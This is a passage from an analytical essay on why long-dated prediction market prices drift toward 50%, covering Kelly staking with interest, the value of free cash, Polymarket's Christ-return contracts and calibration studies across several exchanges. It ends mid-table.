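This redistribution happens only when bets pay out. Suppose the trader with $100 is right and events of this kind happen 80% of the time. That trader would typically catch up with the one who started with $900 after about seven questions, which takes a week if a question settles every day and 35 years if each takes five years. Catching up takes much longer when the difference in skill is smaller. If the traders' beliefs were 70% and 60%, and 70% was the true frequency, it would take about a hundred questions.

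Beygelzimer and colleagues' guarantee is also weak when there are only a few slow questions. Three five-year questions in a row take 15 years. Over those three questions, the limit of 2.3 for a trader who starts with 10% of the money allows the market to do worse than that trader by an average of 0.77 per question. Answering "50%" every time would guarantee a smaller gap, at most 0.69 per question behind anyone. Running a hundred long questions side by side would produce more evidence when they settled, but until then their prices would still reflect traders' starting wealth.

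Price changes can move money between traders before the contract resolves. If news takes the contract from 44 to 60 cents, the trader who bought 146 YES shares has gained about $23, and she can sell them and use the money for other bets. This works well when the news is real evidence about the outcome. But an early sale rewards her for predicting the price, so if the price rose on passing enthusiasm, the gain goes to whoever predicted that enthusiasm. On a fully collateralised exchange, she also has to give up the position before she can use the gain.

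In the meantime, a trader's influence on the price in a slow market depends on money from elsewhere, such as a salary, an inheritance or cryptocurrency gains. Some of it may come from winning bets on questions that resolve sooner. That would make the price more accurate if winning traders are better forecasters and if skill at forecasting next month's elections carries over to events ten years away.

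The evidence on winning traders is mixed, even where bets settle quickly. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that the top 1% of users who made money took 76.5% of the profits. Their results persisted only modestly from month to month, and the researchers say even this may reflect sample selection rather than skill. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a study by Joshua Della Vedova found that more accurate traders were no more profitable, because they usually bought after the price had moved.

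A forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money, even without fees or delays. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) give an example with three possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market prices them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster puts them at 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market, but would lose 28% of her bankroll on average by Kelly betting. Gu and colleagues explain that Kelly betting treats the forecast as the truth. Her expected logarithmic score is worse than the market's because she gave only 4% to the most likely outcome. Kelly betting moves money towards people with good logarithmic scores, who may not be accurate by other measures.

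### When less accurate traders help

Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue that keeping inaccurate traders in the market can improve the forecast, which would make slow redistribution matter less. They simulated two traders with fixed beliefs of 30% and 80% who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 60%. When both staked the full Kelly amount, the trader at 80% eventually won all the money and the price settled at 80 cents. When both staked 1% of the Kelly amount, neither went broke, and the price averaged about 60 cents in the long run. This is compatible with the guarantee of Beygelzimer and colleagues, which is only that the price will be nearly as good as the best trader. If no trader holds the right belief, two who are wrong in opposite directions can produce a better price together than either would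 alone.

Bottazzi and Giachini repeated the experiment with a million independent runs for each of several true probabilities and found that the average price usually still missed the truth. The error shrinks towards zero as stakes shrink, but staking 1% of the Kelly amount implies a risk aversion of 75 or more, and in one laboratory experiment at most 6% of people had a risk aversion above 1.37. At more realistic stakes, such as a half or a quarter of the Kelly amount, the errors were much larger. The price can even be less accurate than one of the traders' beliefs. When the true probability was 20%, the traders believed 10% and 32%, and both staked 96% of the Kelly amount, the price averaged 31.9 cents, which is further from the truth than the 10% belief.

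Keeping less accurate traders can help, but it doesn't always, and the benefit that Kets and colleagues found also depends on bets settling. When the price is above the true probability, YES buyers lose money on average, so their weight falls and the price comes back down. The reverse happens when the price is too low. Each simulation ran for 100,000 rounds, but in a market whose questions take five years, the less accurate traders survive because hardly anyone has lost a bet yet, so the weights haven't adjusted to bring the price closer to the true probability.

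## Kelly betting when the payoff is years away

Kelly bettors hold back part of their bankroll, and so far we have assumed that this money earns nothing. The assumption hardly matters for a bet that settles in an evening. Over several years, money held in a bond would earn interest, and every dollar staked gives up that interest.

### The stake when idle money earns a return

Suppose a trader stakes a fraction f of her bankroll on YES at price p and buys bonds with the rest. By settlement, the bonds have grown by a factor of R. Her bankroll is multiplied by (1 − f)R + f/p if the event happens and by (1 − f)R if it doesn't, so she chooses f to maximise

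q ln[(1 − f)R + f/p] + (1 − q) ln[(1 − f)R].

Taking R out of both logarithms gives

ln R + q ln[1 − f + f/(pR)] + (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

The first term is the same whatever she stakes. The rest is the ordinary Kelly problem with pR in place of p, so she bets as if the price were pR:

f = (q − pR)/(1 − pR).

The stake reaches zero at q = pR, the upper edge of Page and Clemen's no-trade range. For NO, the same steps give a stake of [1 − q − (1 − p)R]/[1 − (1 − p)R], which reaches zero at the lower edge.

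Maresca's trader, who believes the probability is 60% and can buy at 50 cents, stakes 20% of her bankroll if R is 1. At R = 1.1, which is about two years of interest at 5%, she stakes 11%. At R = 1.2, which takes about three years and nine months at the same rate, she stakes nothing.

With an outside return, the price Kelly bettors set also no longer equals their average belief weighted by wealth. In the earlier example, a trader with $900 believed 40%, another with $100 believed 80%, and the price was 44 cents. At R = 1.1, the richer trader would no longer bet at that price, because NO costs 56 cents, which would grow to 61.6 cents in a bond, and he expects NO to pay only 60 cents on average. The two traders want the same number of shares when the price is 48.1 cents, and they then trade 119 shares instead of 146.

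### Growth per year

With no outside return, a 60% belief and a 50-cent price are worth

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020

in log wealth per bet, or growth of about 2%. A trader who finds a new bet like this every week adds 1.05 to her log wealth in a year, which typically turns $1,000 into about $2,850, although she would still lose money in roughly one year out of five. If each bet takes two years, the same edge is worth 1% a year.

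The next table adds an outside return of 5% a year. It assumes the trader is right about the 60% and always finds an equally good bet when the previous one settles.

| Wait for each bet | Kelly stake | Typical growth per year beyond the bond's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 19.9% | 182% |
| 1 month | 19.7% | 26% |
| 6 months | 18.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 year | 15.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 years | 10.9% | 0.24% |
| 3 years | 5.0% | 0.03% |

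As the wait gets longer, the growth from the bet shrinks much faster than the Kelly stake. With a two-year wait, the stake is still more than a tenth of her bankroll, but on a bankroll of $10,000 the bet adds about $24 a year. An hour of her time spent reading the contract's rules could be worth more than that.

### Several bets and one bankroll

Traders who are good at finding wrong prices have more uses for their money, so locking it up costs them more. Suppose that every week for the next two years, a trader expects to find a one-week contract that costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying $1. She can also buy a two-year contract with the same price and odds. If she stakes a fifth of her free cash on each weekly bet, that cash will typically grow eightfold over the two years, while money in the long bet can at most double. Ignoring interest, her best stake on the two-year contract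 is then about 0.5% of her bankroll, instead of 20%.

Her stake on the long bet doesn't fall to zero, because the weekly bets might go badly and the long bet would then give her a second chance. She stays out altogether only if she has a safe alternative that pays enough. If she can earn 1% a month on contracts that are almost certain to pay out, R over two years is 1.27. Fifty cents would grow to 63.5 cents, so a 60% chance of a dollar isn't worth buying for 50 cents.

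Her Kelly stake also depends on how many bets she has open at once. It is 20% of her bankroll for one bet of this kind, 19.2% each for two independent bets, and 16.5% each for five, or 83% in total. With ten, she stakes about 10% on each and has almost nothing left, so she has to take money from other good bets to fund a long-dated contract.

The cost of waiting depends on a trader's capital as well as their skill. A large fund with more money than good bets may have nothing better to do with its spare cash than buy bonds, so it can wait as cheaply as someone with no skill at all. Waiting costs the most for traders who find many wrong prices but have little money, and they are the most likely to leave a long-dated contract alone.

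Some automated traders build this into their rules. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe a program that uses a language model's forecasts to trade on Polymarket. It ranks possible bets by expected return per month,

(q/p − 1) × 30 / (days to settlement),

and keeps the top four. It stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount on each, subject to limits on its total exposure. By this measure, the two-year contract at 50 cents scores 0.8% a month. A contract at 90 cents that the program thinks is worth 92, and which settles in three days, scores 22%.

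In a replay of the program's archived decisions, these rules returned 15.9% on the money staked, while betting a flat $10 on every favourable forecast lost 10.7%. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because the profit was $131 on 42 trades and the replay didn't test the time adjustment separately from the other rules. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

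### The value of free cash

The value of free cash is what a trader gains by having a dollar now instead of at settlement. It changes with the other bets available. When it is high, NO holders will pay a few cents for YES shares they believe are worthless, so they can get their money back early.

Neyman used this idea to explain the price of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Three days after it opened, traders had bet more than $100,000 on it and YES cost about three cents. A sceptic who wanted to push the price down to one cent would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year to win about $13,000.

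The YES purchases are harder to explain. Neyman's preferred explanation, suggested by a friend who trades on Polymarket, is that the buyers expected NO holders to want their cash back later in the year. If an exciting election came along, NO holders would sell to free their money. The price of YES might then reach six cents, and a buyer at three cents would double her money on an event she considered impossible. Neyman doubted that the buyers believed in a 3% chance, that they expected Polymarket to rule wrongly, or that so many people would spend hundreds of dollars on a joke.

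Neyman's evidence came from the 2024 election. In June of that year, Polymarket gave the Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky, but he thought the true chance was about 1%. If he was right, buying NO at 93.5 cents had an expected return of about 16% a year with little risk. He thought traders passed this up because they wanted cash for other bets. The 16% depends heavily on his estimate. If the true chance was 3%, the expected return was only about 9% a year, and part of that would compensate for the risk that Polymarket failed or ruled wrongly.

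Buying YES for this reason loses money if the return that NO holders require stays the same. At a constant 4% a year, YES is worth 3.8 cents with a year left before settlement, 1.9 cents with six months left and 1.0 cent with three months left. Someone who buys at 3.8 cents breaks even halfway through the year only if the required return has doubled to about 8%.

Polymarket gave people another reason to bid for YES by paying rewards to traders who kept orders in the order book. When a price was below 10 cents, traders had to post orders on both sides to qualify. A trader known for his success on Manifold, a play-money site, said he knew the largest YES holders and that both the rewards and the expected demand for cash were part of their reasoning.

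### The Christ contracts in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 contract behaved much like a slightly risky bond. Gebele and Matthes report that NO traded at about 96 cents for months, which gave buyers 4.2% by settlement. According to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), people bet about $3.3 million on the contract over the year. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* explains that the 5.5% in that headline is the annualised gain for those who bought NO in April. A US Treasury bill paid about 4%, so a premium of 1.5 percentage points for using a cryptocurrency betting site explains the price even if no traders were rushing to get cash. Someone who bought YES at three cents could have sold at a profit that spring, but anyone who held YES until settlement lost their whole stake.

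A new Polymarket contract pays YES holders if Christ returns before 2027. YES cost 1.8 cents on 3 January 2026, according to CoinDesk's *Odds of Jesus Christ appearing in 2026 double, beating return on bitcoin* (2026). Unless Polymarket also paid her to hold the position, a buyer of NO at that price would earn 1.8% in a year, less than a Treasury bill would pay. By early February, YES had risen to about four cents.

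The rise came mostly from a second contract that Polymarket had opened, and had little to do with religion or the value of free cash. The second contract was on whether the price of the first would be above five cents between midnight and 1 a.m. on 17 February, so anyone holding YES on it could profit by buying YES on the first to push up its price. Edelstein (2026) reports in *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* that the first contract's price had been around 2.5 cents before the second appeared and peaked at 4.7 cents on 10 February. It never reached five cents, and the second contract settled at zero after more than $665,000 of trading. Edelstein quotes the economist Rajiv Sethi, who wrote that most traders knew the true chance was zero and were "trying to out-think each other".

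Locked-up capital makes this kind of manipulation cheaper. To hold the price above five cents, the manipulators had to buy every YES share offered at that price. For each $1,000 they spent, their opponents had to lock up $19,000 for ten and a half months to earn about 6% a year. Enough people accepted those terms to keep the price below five cents, but not enough to keep it at 2.5 cents.

The side bet also shows how a YES buyer can double her money in a month for a reason other than the one Neyman gave. Other YES buyers have done badly, and Blaze Media's *No one knows the day or hour of Jesus’ return* (November 2026) reported that one trader had lost $58,000. *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (Parry, 2026) reported that by December traders had exchanged more than $70 million on the contract, and that YES had cost between one and four cents for most of the year.

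Neyman predicted that such contracts would be most expensive in election years, when traders want cash for other bets. The United States held midterm elections in November 2026, but Parry's range can't be used to test the prediction, because the annual return at a given price depends on the time left until settlement. When YES trades at two cents, NO buyers earn 2% a year if settlement is a year away and 13% a year if it is two months away. Gebele and Matthes estimate that traders required higher returns on near-certain contracts before the 2024 election than after it. This fits the prediction, but Polymarket also had many more traders after the election, and more of its contracts settled quickly.

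Neyman suggested a contract that everyone knows will resolve NO on a given date. It would be a cleaner test because its YES price would depend only on how much traders wanted their cash and how far they trusted the platform.

### Buterin's bets on the 2020 election

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, learned the cost of locking up money by betting on the 2020 US presidential election after it was over. In *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, he says he first bet $2,000 against Donald Trump before the vote, using Augur, a prediction market that runs on Ethereum. After news organisations declared Joe Biden the winner, shares that paid $1 if Trump lost still cost about 85 cents, and they stayed near that price for more than a month. They rose to only 88 cents when the Supreme Court rejected Trump's challenge on 11 December.

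Buterin kept buying until he held more than 367,000 shares. He tied up $308,249 for an average of about two months and made $56,803, a return of 18%, or about 175% a year.

The return looks less remarkable when all the capital behind the bet is counted. Buterin's wealth was in ether, Ethereum's currency, and he didn't want to sell it and miss a rise in its price. Instead he borrowed digital dollars against it. To be safe if ether fell, he pledged more than three dollars' worth for every dollar he borrowed, so the bet tied up about $1 million. Allowing for a 3% chance that Augur would fail, he put the return at about 35% a year. That is still high, and he also kept any gains on the ether. But he found it understandable that 35% didn't impress people used to cryptocurrencies that sometimes rise a hundredfold.

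Trump's supporters needed only about $60,000 to take the other side of Buterin's bets. Buterin thinks this imbalance in the capital each side needs also explains why candidates with no real chance often trade as high as five cents.

He considered other explanations for the price. Traders might have feared that somebody would rig Augur's ruling, but the cheapest way to profit from an attack would have been to buy a share that paid out if Augur declared the question invalid, and that share cost less than two cents. The software was hard to use, and he could usually trade only $5,000 to $10,000 at a time before the price moved against him. He also suspects that many people saw the opportunity but assumed there was a good reason nobody else was taking it. He came away thinking capital costs mattered much more than he had believed, though one trader's experience can't show how much of the 15-cent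 gap each cause explains.

In the same essay, Buterin calculates how hard it is to fully correct a wrong price. A Kelly bettor who puts the probability at 50% stakes a sixth of her bankroll when the price is 40 cents, but only 5.7% when it is 47 cents. These figures assume no outside return. If the contract takes a year to settle and money earns 5% elsewhere, the stakes fall to 13.8% and 1.3%. The wait cuts the first stake by about a sixth and the second by more than three-quarters, so the last few cents of an error may remain even when many traders can see it.

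### Whether selling early avoids the wait

A trader can buy a ten-year contract now and sell it next month, but the next owner then has to wait and will pay less because of it.

Suppose everyone who might buy a contract thinks the event is 60% likely and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The most they will pay is 60 cents discounted at 5% a year over the time remaining.

| Years to settlement | Most that a buyer will pay |
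|---|---|
| 5 | 47.0 cents |
| 4 | 49.4 cents |
| 3 | 51.8 cents |
| 2 | 54.4 cents |
| 1 | 57.1 cents |

A trader who buys at 47.0 cents and sells a year later at 49.4 has made 5%, the same as the bond would have paid. The next owner requires the same return, so five people who each hold the contract for a year need the same total discount as one person who holds it for five years.

Selling early helps if other people come to share the trader's view. Suppose she buys a two-year contract at 50 cents because she thinks the event has a 60% chance, and a month later, after a new poll, everyone else agrees. Buyers will then pay up to 54.6 cents, so she can make 9% in a month. She gives up about half of the ten cents she expected from holding the contract, because the buyer has to wait another 23 months for the payout.

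With a five-year contract, even selling early can lose her money. If everyone agrees with her probability after a month, a new buyer will still pay at most 47.2 cents, so she would lose 2.8 cents a share by selling. She could do better only if a NO holder wanted cash badly enough to pay more for her share and redeem the pair, which is what Neyman's YES buyers are hoping for.

### Whether lenders would close the gap

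Another objection is that a trader who needs cash could borrow it. A NO share on the return of Christ is almost certain to pay a dollar, so a bank should be willing to lend against it at an ordinary interest rate. Banks are far larger than prediction markets. If they competed to make such loans, free cash would be worth no more on Polymarket than anywhere else, and returns like the 16% on Kentucky would disappear.

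This is right about the excess return, but traders would still have to cover ordinary interest while they wait. If a bank lends to them at 4% a year, YES could still cost 3.8 cents with a year to go.

There is also little sign that lenders have eliminated even the excess. Gebele and Matthes found that before the 2024 election, the returns Polymarket traders required moved only loosely with interest rates on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service. The correlation was 0.30 for contracts 90 days from settlement and 0.18 for those 180 days away. The link with US Treasury yields was weak throughout. These estimates are noisy, but the rates should have moved together more closely if money had flowed freely between Polymarket and outside lenders. Moving money onto the platform required cryptocurrency and sometimes took several days, and Polymarket was closed to Americans at the time.

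Buterin did have a lender, and at the 3.5% a year he quotes, two months' interest on $308,249 would be about $1,800, a small fraction of his profit. But the loan was secured by his ether, not by the election shares, so only somebody who already owned about $1 million in other assets could have made the same trade.

Lending against the contract itself is harder when the outcome is in doubt. If a bank lends 40 cents against a YES share costing 50 cents, its collateral becomes worthless if the event doesn't happen, which may be half the time, so it will want other collateral or a much higher interest rate. A Kelly bettor with a single good bet doesn't need the loan anyway, because she already has more money than she wants to stake.

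## How accurate long-dated prices have been

Market records can test these models. If the cost of waiting pushes prices towards 50%, contracts at 80 cents should pay out more than 80% of the time and contracts at 20 cents less than 20%, and both gaps should widen as settlement gets further away. The return available elsewhere limits how large the gaps should be. Traders who knew the true probability and could earn 5% a year elsewhere would keep buying YES at 80 cents as long as its expected return was higher than that. The true probability behind an 80-cent price could then be at most 80.3% a month before settlement, 82% at six months and 84% at a year. A larger gap would mean that traders required a higher return or that something else was affecting the price.

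### Intrade, 2002 to 2007

Page and Clemen used 512,612 trades in 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007. The markets ran for 27 to 649 days and covered sport, politics and other subjects such as the Academy Awards.

Many of the markets depended on each other. For example, only one nominee can win a given Oscar. Page and Clemen therefore grouped the markets into 597 competitions, treating all those about George W. Bush's re-election as one. They drew ten trades at random from each competition so that the US presidency, with tens of thousands of trades, wouldn't dominate the results. Then they estimated how often events happened at each price.

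| Price | Frequency, all markets | Frequency, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Outside politics, prices were only slightly off. Prices leaned towards 50% more strongly in trades made over 100 days before settlement than in later ones, in politics and elsewhere, although the estimates for the early trades are less precise. Trading volume made no significant difference.

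Ordinary interest cannot explain gaps this large. Traders would have to require a 9% return over the remaining wait to price a contract with a true chance of 87.4% at 80 cents. For 80-cent political contracts, they would have to require 16%. These returns are high because the average market lasted less than seven months from start to finish.

Page and Clemen also checked whether anyone could have profited from the pattern. They estimated it on markets that opened before mid-January 2005 and used it to trade in the later ones. One strategy followed the estimated curve closely and returned 5.25% on average. It bought YES between 8 and 10 cents or above 61 cents and bet against the event at all other prices. A cruder strategy, buying above 50 cents and selling below, returned 9.55%.

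Those returns are not adjusted for the time traders had to wait for their money. A discount rate of 15% eliminated the gains from the strategy that followed the curve, and a rate of 25% eliminated those from the cruder one. Someone whose alternative was a 4% bond would have kept most of the profit. So either Intrade's traders wanted a much higher return than a bond pays, or something besides the wait made favourites too cheap.

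Page and Clemen say they can't tell which, but they suggest that skilled traders may require a high return because they have other good bets to make. Intrade paid interest at a bank's rate, but only on balances above $20,000, and prices were still biased.

Prices near 0 and 100 fit the model worst. Under it, waiting should distort these prices the most, but on Intrade they were close to how often the events happened. Many lay beyond the limits of 1/R and 1 − 1/R, which Page and Clemen concede their model can't explain. They also warn against reading much into this good calibration, because an event can't happen more than 100% of the time, so the gap between price and frequency has to shrink as the price approaches 100.

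### Vote shares in Iowa

Long-dated prices look more accurate in the record of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared the exchange's prices with 964 national polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer than the poll to the final result 74% of the time. It also significantly outperformed the polls in all five elections when forecasting more than 100 days ahead.

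But these contracts paid according to each candidate's share of the two-party vote, rather than a dollar for a win, so a price of 53 cents was a forecast of 53% of the vote. The bias towards 50 cents that Page and Clemen found would be hard to detect in such a market. Suppose the wait for payment pulls every price a tenth of the way towards 50 cents. A contract on a candidate heading for 54% of the vote then trades at 53.6 cents, an error too small to notice next to the error in a poll. A contract on the same candidate winning might fall from 80 cents to 77.

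Polls are also a weak benchmark long before an election, because they record how people would vote at the time of the poll. If early leads tend to shrink, a price that leans towards an even split will often be closer to the result than the poll is. The 964 polls also all concern the same five elections, so they are not independent tests. The Iowa record does show that a market can carry useful information months before the event, but prices of contracts that pay all or nothing could still be biased.

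### PredictIt, Kalshi and Polymarket

Later studies of win-or-lose contracts disagree about whether the bias grows with the horizon. Restocchi, McGroarty and Gerding, in *The Temporal Evolution of Mispricing in Prediction Markets*, examined all 3,363 political markets that traded on PredictIt between October 2014 and November 2016. They added up the gaps between prices and how often contracts won, on both sides of 50 cents, so a positive total means prices leaned towards 50%. In markets that ran for more than 50 days, the total averaged 0.008 over the last 50 days, too small to distinguish from zero, and was 0.151 on the last day. In markets that lasted ten days or less, it averaged 0.038 and was 0.058 on the last day.

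The cost of waiting predicts the reverse, since tying up money for one day costs almost nothing. Restocchi and colleagues attribute the pattern to herding by people drawn in by news coverage at the end. This is hard to reconcile with their own measure, because herding into the favourite should make it too expensive, and they found favourites too cheap. Their evidence also doesn't cover the period beyond 100 days, where Page and Clemen found the strongest bias.

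In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) followed 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, taking one price a day for up to ten days before the close. Buyers lost over 60% of their money on contracts priced at 10 cents or less and made a small profit on those above 50 cents. To measure this bias, the researchers estimated how much a contract's average profit rises with its price. If prices were right, it wouldn't rise at all. Profit rose by 0.36 cents for every extra ten cents of price on the closing day, 0.29 cents five days earlier and 0.38 cents ten days earlier. So the bias didn't grow with time to the close, although the average pricing error did.

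Ten days is too short to test the cost of waiting, because at 5% a year an 80-cent stake loses only about a tenth of a cent in that time. The Kalshi data do show that a strong favourite-longshot bias can exist when waiting costs practically nothing. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found something similar in 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports matches. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life and became less so as it approached expiry.

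Le looked further ahead. For each subject and horizon, he fitted a recalibration slope b, which relates the odds implied by the price to the odds of the event:

ln(odds of the event) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The constant a captures any general tilt towards YES or NO. A slope of 1 means the prices are spread out correctly, a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table shows Le's slopes for Kalshi. Its last column converts the slope beyond a month into a frequency, ignoring the tilt.

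| Subject | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over a month | How often an 80-cent contract pays, over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 92% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 92% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 87% |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 87% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 84% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 79% |

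The average slope across subjects and trade sizes rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. Le writes that prices in every subject lean towards 50% at long range, but his figure for entertainment is an exception. Much of the detail in the table may also be due to chance. After allowing for trades on the same event sharing an outcome, Le attributed about half of the variation between slopes to estimation noise and about a fifth of the total to the horizon.

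Sports prices follow the predicted pattern, leaning toward 50 cents hardly at all in the last week but strongly more than a month out. The lean is again too large for locked-up capital to explain, because paying 80 cents for a 92% chance gives an expected return of 15%, several times what a bond would earn over a sports season. Political prices lean just as strongly two to seven days before the close as they do months ahead. At a slope of 1.83, an 80-cent contract pays out about 93% of the time, an average return of 16% in less than a week, which is higher than any plausible charge for locked-up cash.

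On Polymarket, political prices leaned towards 50% too, with an average slope of 1.45, against 1.06 for both sports and crypto. It is less clear whether the lean grows with the horizon there. Le reports that it does, but one of his supplementary tables gives political slopes of 1.98 at two to seven days and 1.09 beyond a month. The averages in that table also don't match those in his main text. For Polymarket's daily temperature contracts, *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that pooling horizons can mix beliefs about distant longshots with confidence in favourites near the contract's end.

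Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that returns on Polymarket differed greatly by topic. In politics, purchases below 10 cents lost 46% of the money spent, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 1.4%. In sports, neither return was distinguishable from zero. They tested whether the bias is smaller where betting against a longshot takes less cash, as it should be if tied-up cash causes it.

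Polymarket lets contracts share collateral in some events where exactly one outcome can win. In a three-way election, one dollar can back a full set of YES shares, one for each candidate, where separate contracts would need three dollars. If scarce cash kept longshots overpriced, sharing collateral should reduce the losses of people who buy them. Instead, longshot buyers lost 25.8% in events with shared collateral and 9.8% in the others. With every contract weighted equally, the losses were 7.8% and 5.9%. This counts against the idea that collateral explains most of the overpricing. It can't show that sharing collateral does harm, because the two groups contain different kinds of events. An election with many hopeless candidates, for example, may attract more careless bets than a question with two answers.

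The studies also disagree about politics. Le found the worst calibration there, while Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker relation between price and profit in politics than in most other subjects. This may be partly because Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract once a day, whereas Le's estimates give large trades more influence. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.74 for large political trades and 1.19 for single-contract ones.

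There is no clear sign that the bias has shrunk over the years. In the Kalshi data of Bürgi and colleagues, the rise in profit per ten cents of price fell from 0.48 cents in 2024 to 0.21 cents in early 2025, but it had been 0.23 cents in 2022. Intrade's political prices had a slope of roughly 1.5 to 1.8 when converted to Le's scale, and Kalshi's political prices two decades later have about the same slope.

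### Distant events are also harder to foresee

Forecasts of distant events have larger errors even when nobody has to lock up money. Suppose half of a large set of events will happen. A year ahead, forecasters can at best sort them into one group with a 60% chance and another with a 40% chance. A week ahead, they can sort them into 90% and 10% groups. The average Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.09, although both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A rise in overall error with the horizon is therefore not evidence that the cost of waiting affects prices. The models of that cost predict that contracts on the 60% group will trade below 60 cents.

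Of the six subjects Le studied, politics had the best Brier score, 0.119, but by far the worst calibration. Sports had the worst Brier score, 0.185, even though its prices were almost perfectly calibrated overall. Political traders could tell likely events from unlikely ones very well, but their prices were too close to 50%.

A lean towards 50% can come from the way a crowd combines what its members know, as well as from the cost of waiting. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people have independent evidence that justifies a forecast of 70% each. Someone who saw both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Even with no money involved, events to which this crowd gives 70% will happen 84% of the time.

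This kind of lean could well be stronger for distant events. Months before an election, people rely on scattered hints, but by the last week they have mostly seen the same polls, so there is less private evidence left to combine. Le explains the lean in distant sports prices similarly, saying that forecasts become more speculative when there is less information. Page and Clemen acknowledge that better information near the end might improve calibration, and answer that their model explains the improvement without it, which shows only that the data fit both explanations.

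One way to separate the effect of the cost of waiting from the effect of a question's difficulty is to vary the cost while keeping the difficulty fixed, as Maresca does by simulating interest payments. Another is to study contracts whose outcomes are almost certain, as Gebele and Matthes do. Forecasting sites where nobody stakes real money offer a third comparison.

### Forecasts without money at stake

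Forecasters on Metaculus and PredictionBook, an older site where hobbyists record their predictions, don't stake money, so long-dated questions don't lock up their capital. If their forecasts are less accurate for more distant events, locked-up capital can't be the cause. If their long-range forecasts also lean towards 50%, no financial explanation is needed for the same lean in market prices.

PredictionBook has the longer record, with more than 47,000 predictions from its first 13 years. The next table groups them by horizon. The second row shows the score the same forecasts would have had if perfectly calibrated, and the last row shows how far every forecast should have moved towards 50% to get the best Brier score.

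| | Under 1 year | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.149 | 0.140 |
| Score if perfectly calibrated | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.118 |
| Best move towards 50% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 8.2% |

Surprisingly, scores improve as forecasts look further ahead, probably because of the questions people chose. The long-range questions drew fewer forecasts near 50% and fewer high ones, and it is easy to score well on events that almost everybody expects not to happen. There is evidence that forecasts on a single question improved as the date approached. Comparing long-dated markets with short-dated ones can mislead in the same way, because they are about different things.

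The last row bears more directly on market prices. A lean towards 50% would make its numbers negative, but they are positive at every horizon. These forecasters were too confident even when forecasting more than five years ahead, so a long horizon alone didn't make them underconfident.

But these are individual forecasts, and a market price is more like an average, which is usually less extreme than the opinions behind it. Metaculus's combined forecasts on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions are a closer match, though few of those questions ran for as long as five years. Forecasts on both sites overestimated how often events would happen, and the error seemed to grow with the horizon. Market prices are also too high for unlikely events. For likely events, however, the forecasts on these sites were too high, while prices on Intrade and in most of Kalshi's subjects were too low.

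The record from these sites reproduces the market pattern except for the underpriced favourites. That is some evidence that trading, and not just how far away the event is, causes the underpricing. It doesn't show that locked-up capital is the reason, because trading also involves limited bankrolls, fees and a taste for long shots. Manifold, where people trade with play money, would be a less clean comparison than Metaculus. Its users give up no interest in dollars, but play money staked on a question about 2035 can't be used on next week's questions, so a good trader still has a reason to avoid long bets.

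None of the market studies covers the horizons at which the models predict the largest effects. The longest Intrade market in the data ran for 649 days. Le's Kalshi data span four and a half years, but he groups together all trades made more than a month before the close, and he can use only resolved contracts, which excludes the slowest questions. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe have the same problem with recent purchases, whose results they know only if the market resolved quickly. Theory predicts limits on prices for real-money contracts five or ten years from settlement, but these studies have no outcomes to compare them with.

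## Separating the cost of waiting from real doubt in near-certain contracts

The cost of waiting and misjudged odds can both make a favourite too cheap, but they are easier to separate when hardly anyone doubts the outcome. If everyone knows that a share will pay $1 and it still costs 97 cents, the three-cent discount can't reflect doubt about the outcome. Gebele and Matthes used this idea to measure the cost of waiting on Polymarket.

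### Doubt and discount in one price

They write the price of a contract as

P = E[X] × D,

where X is the payoff (1 or 0), E[X] is the probability that the contract pays, and D is today's value of a certain dollar at settlement. The gap between the price and $1 is then

1 − P = (1 − E[X]) + E[X](1 − D).

Doubt about the outcome accounts for 1 − E[X] of the gap, and the settlement discount accounts for the remaining E[X](1 − D). The table shows this split for a wait that makes a guaranteed dollar worth 96 cents.

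| Chance of paying | Price | Doubt | Settlement discount |
|---|---|---|---|
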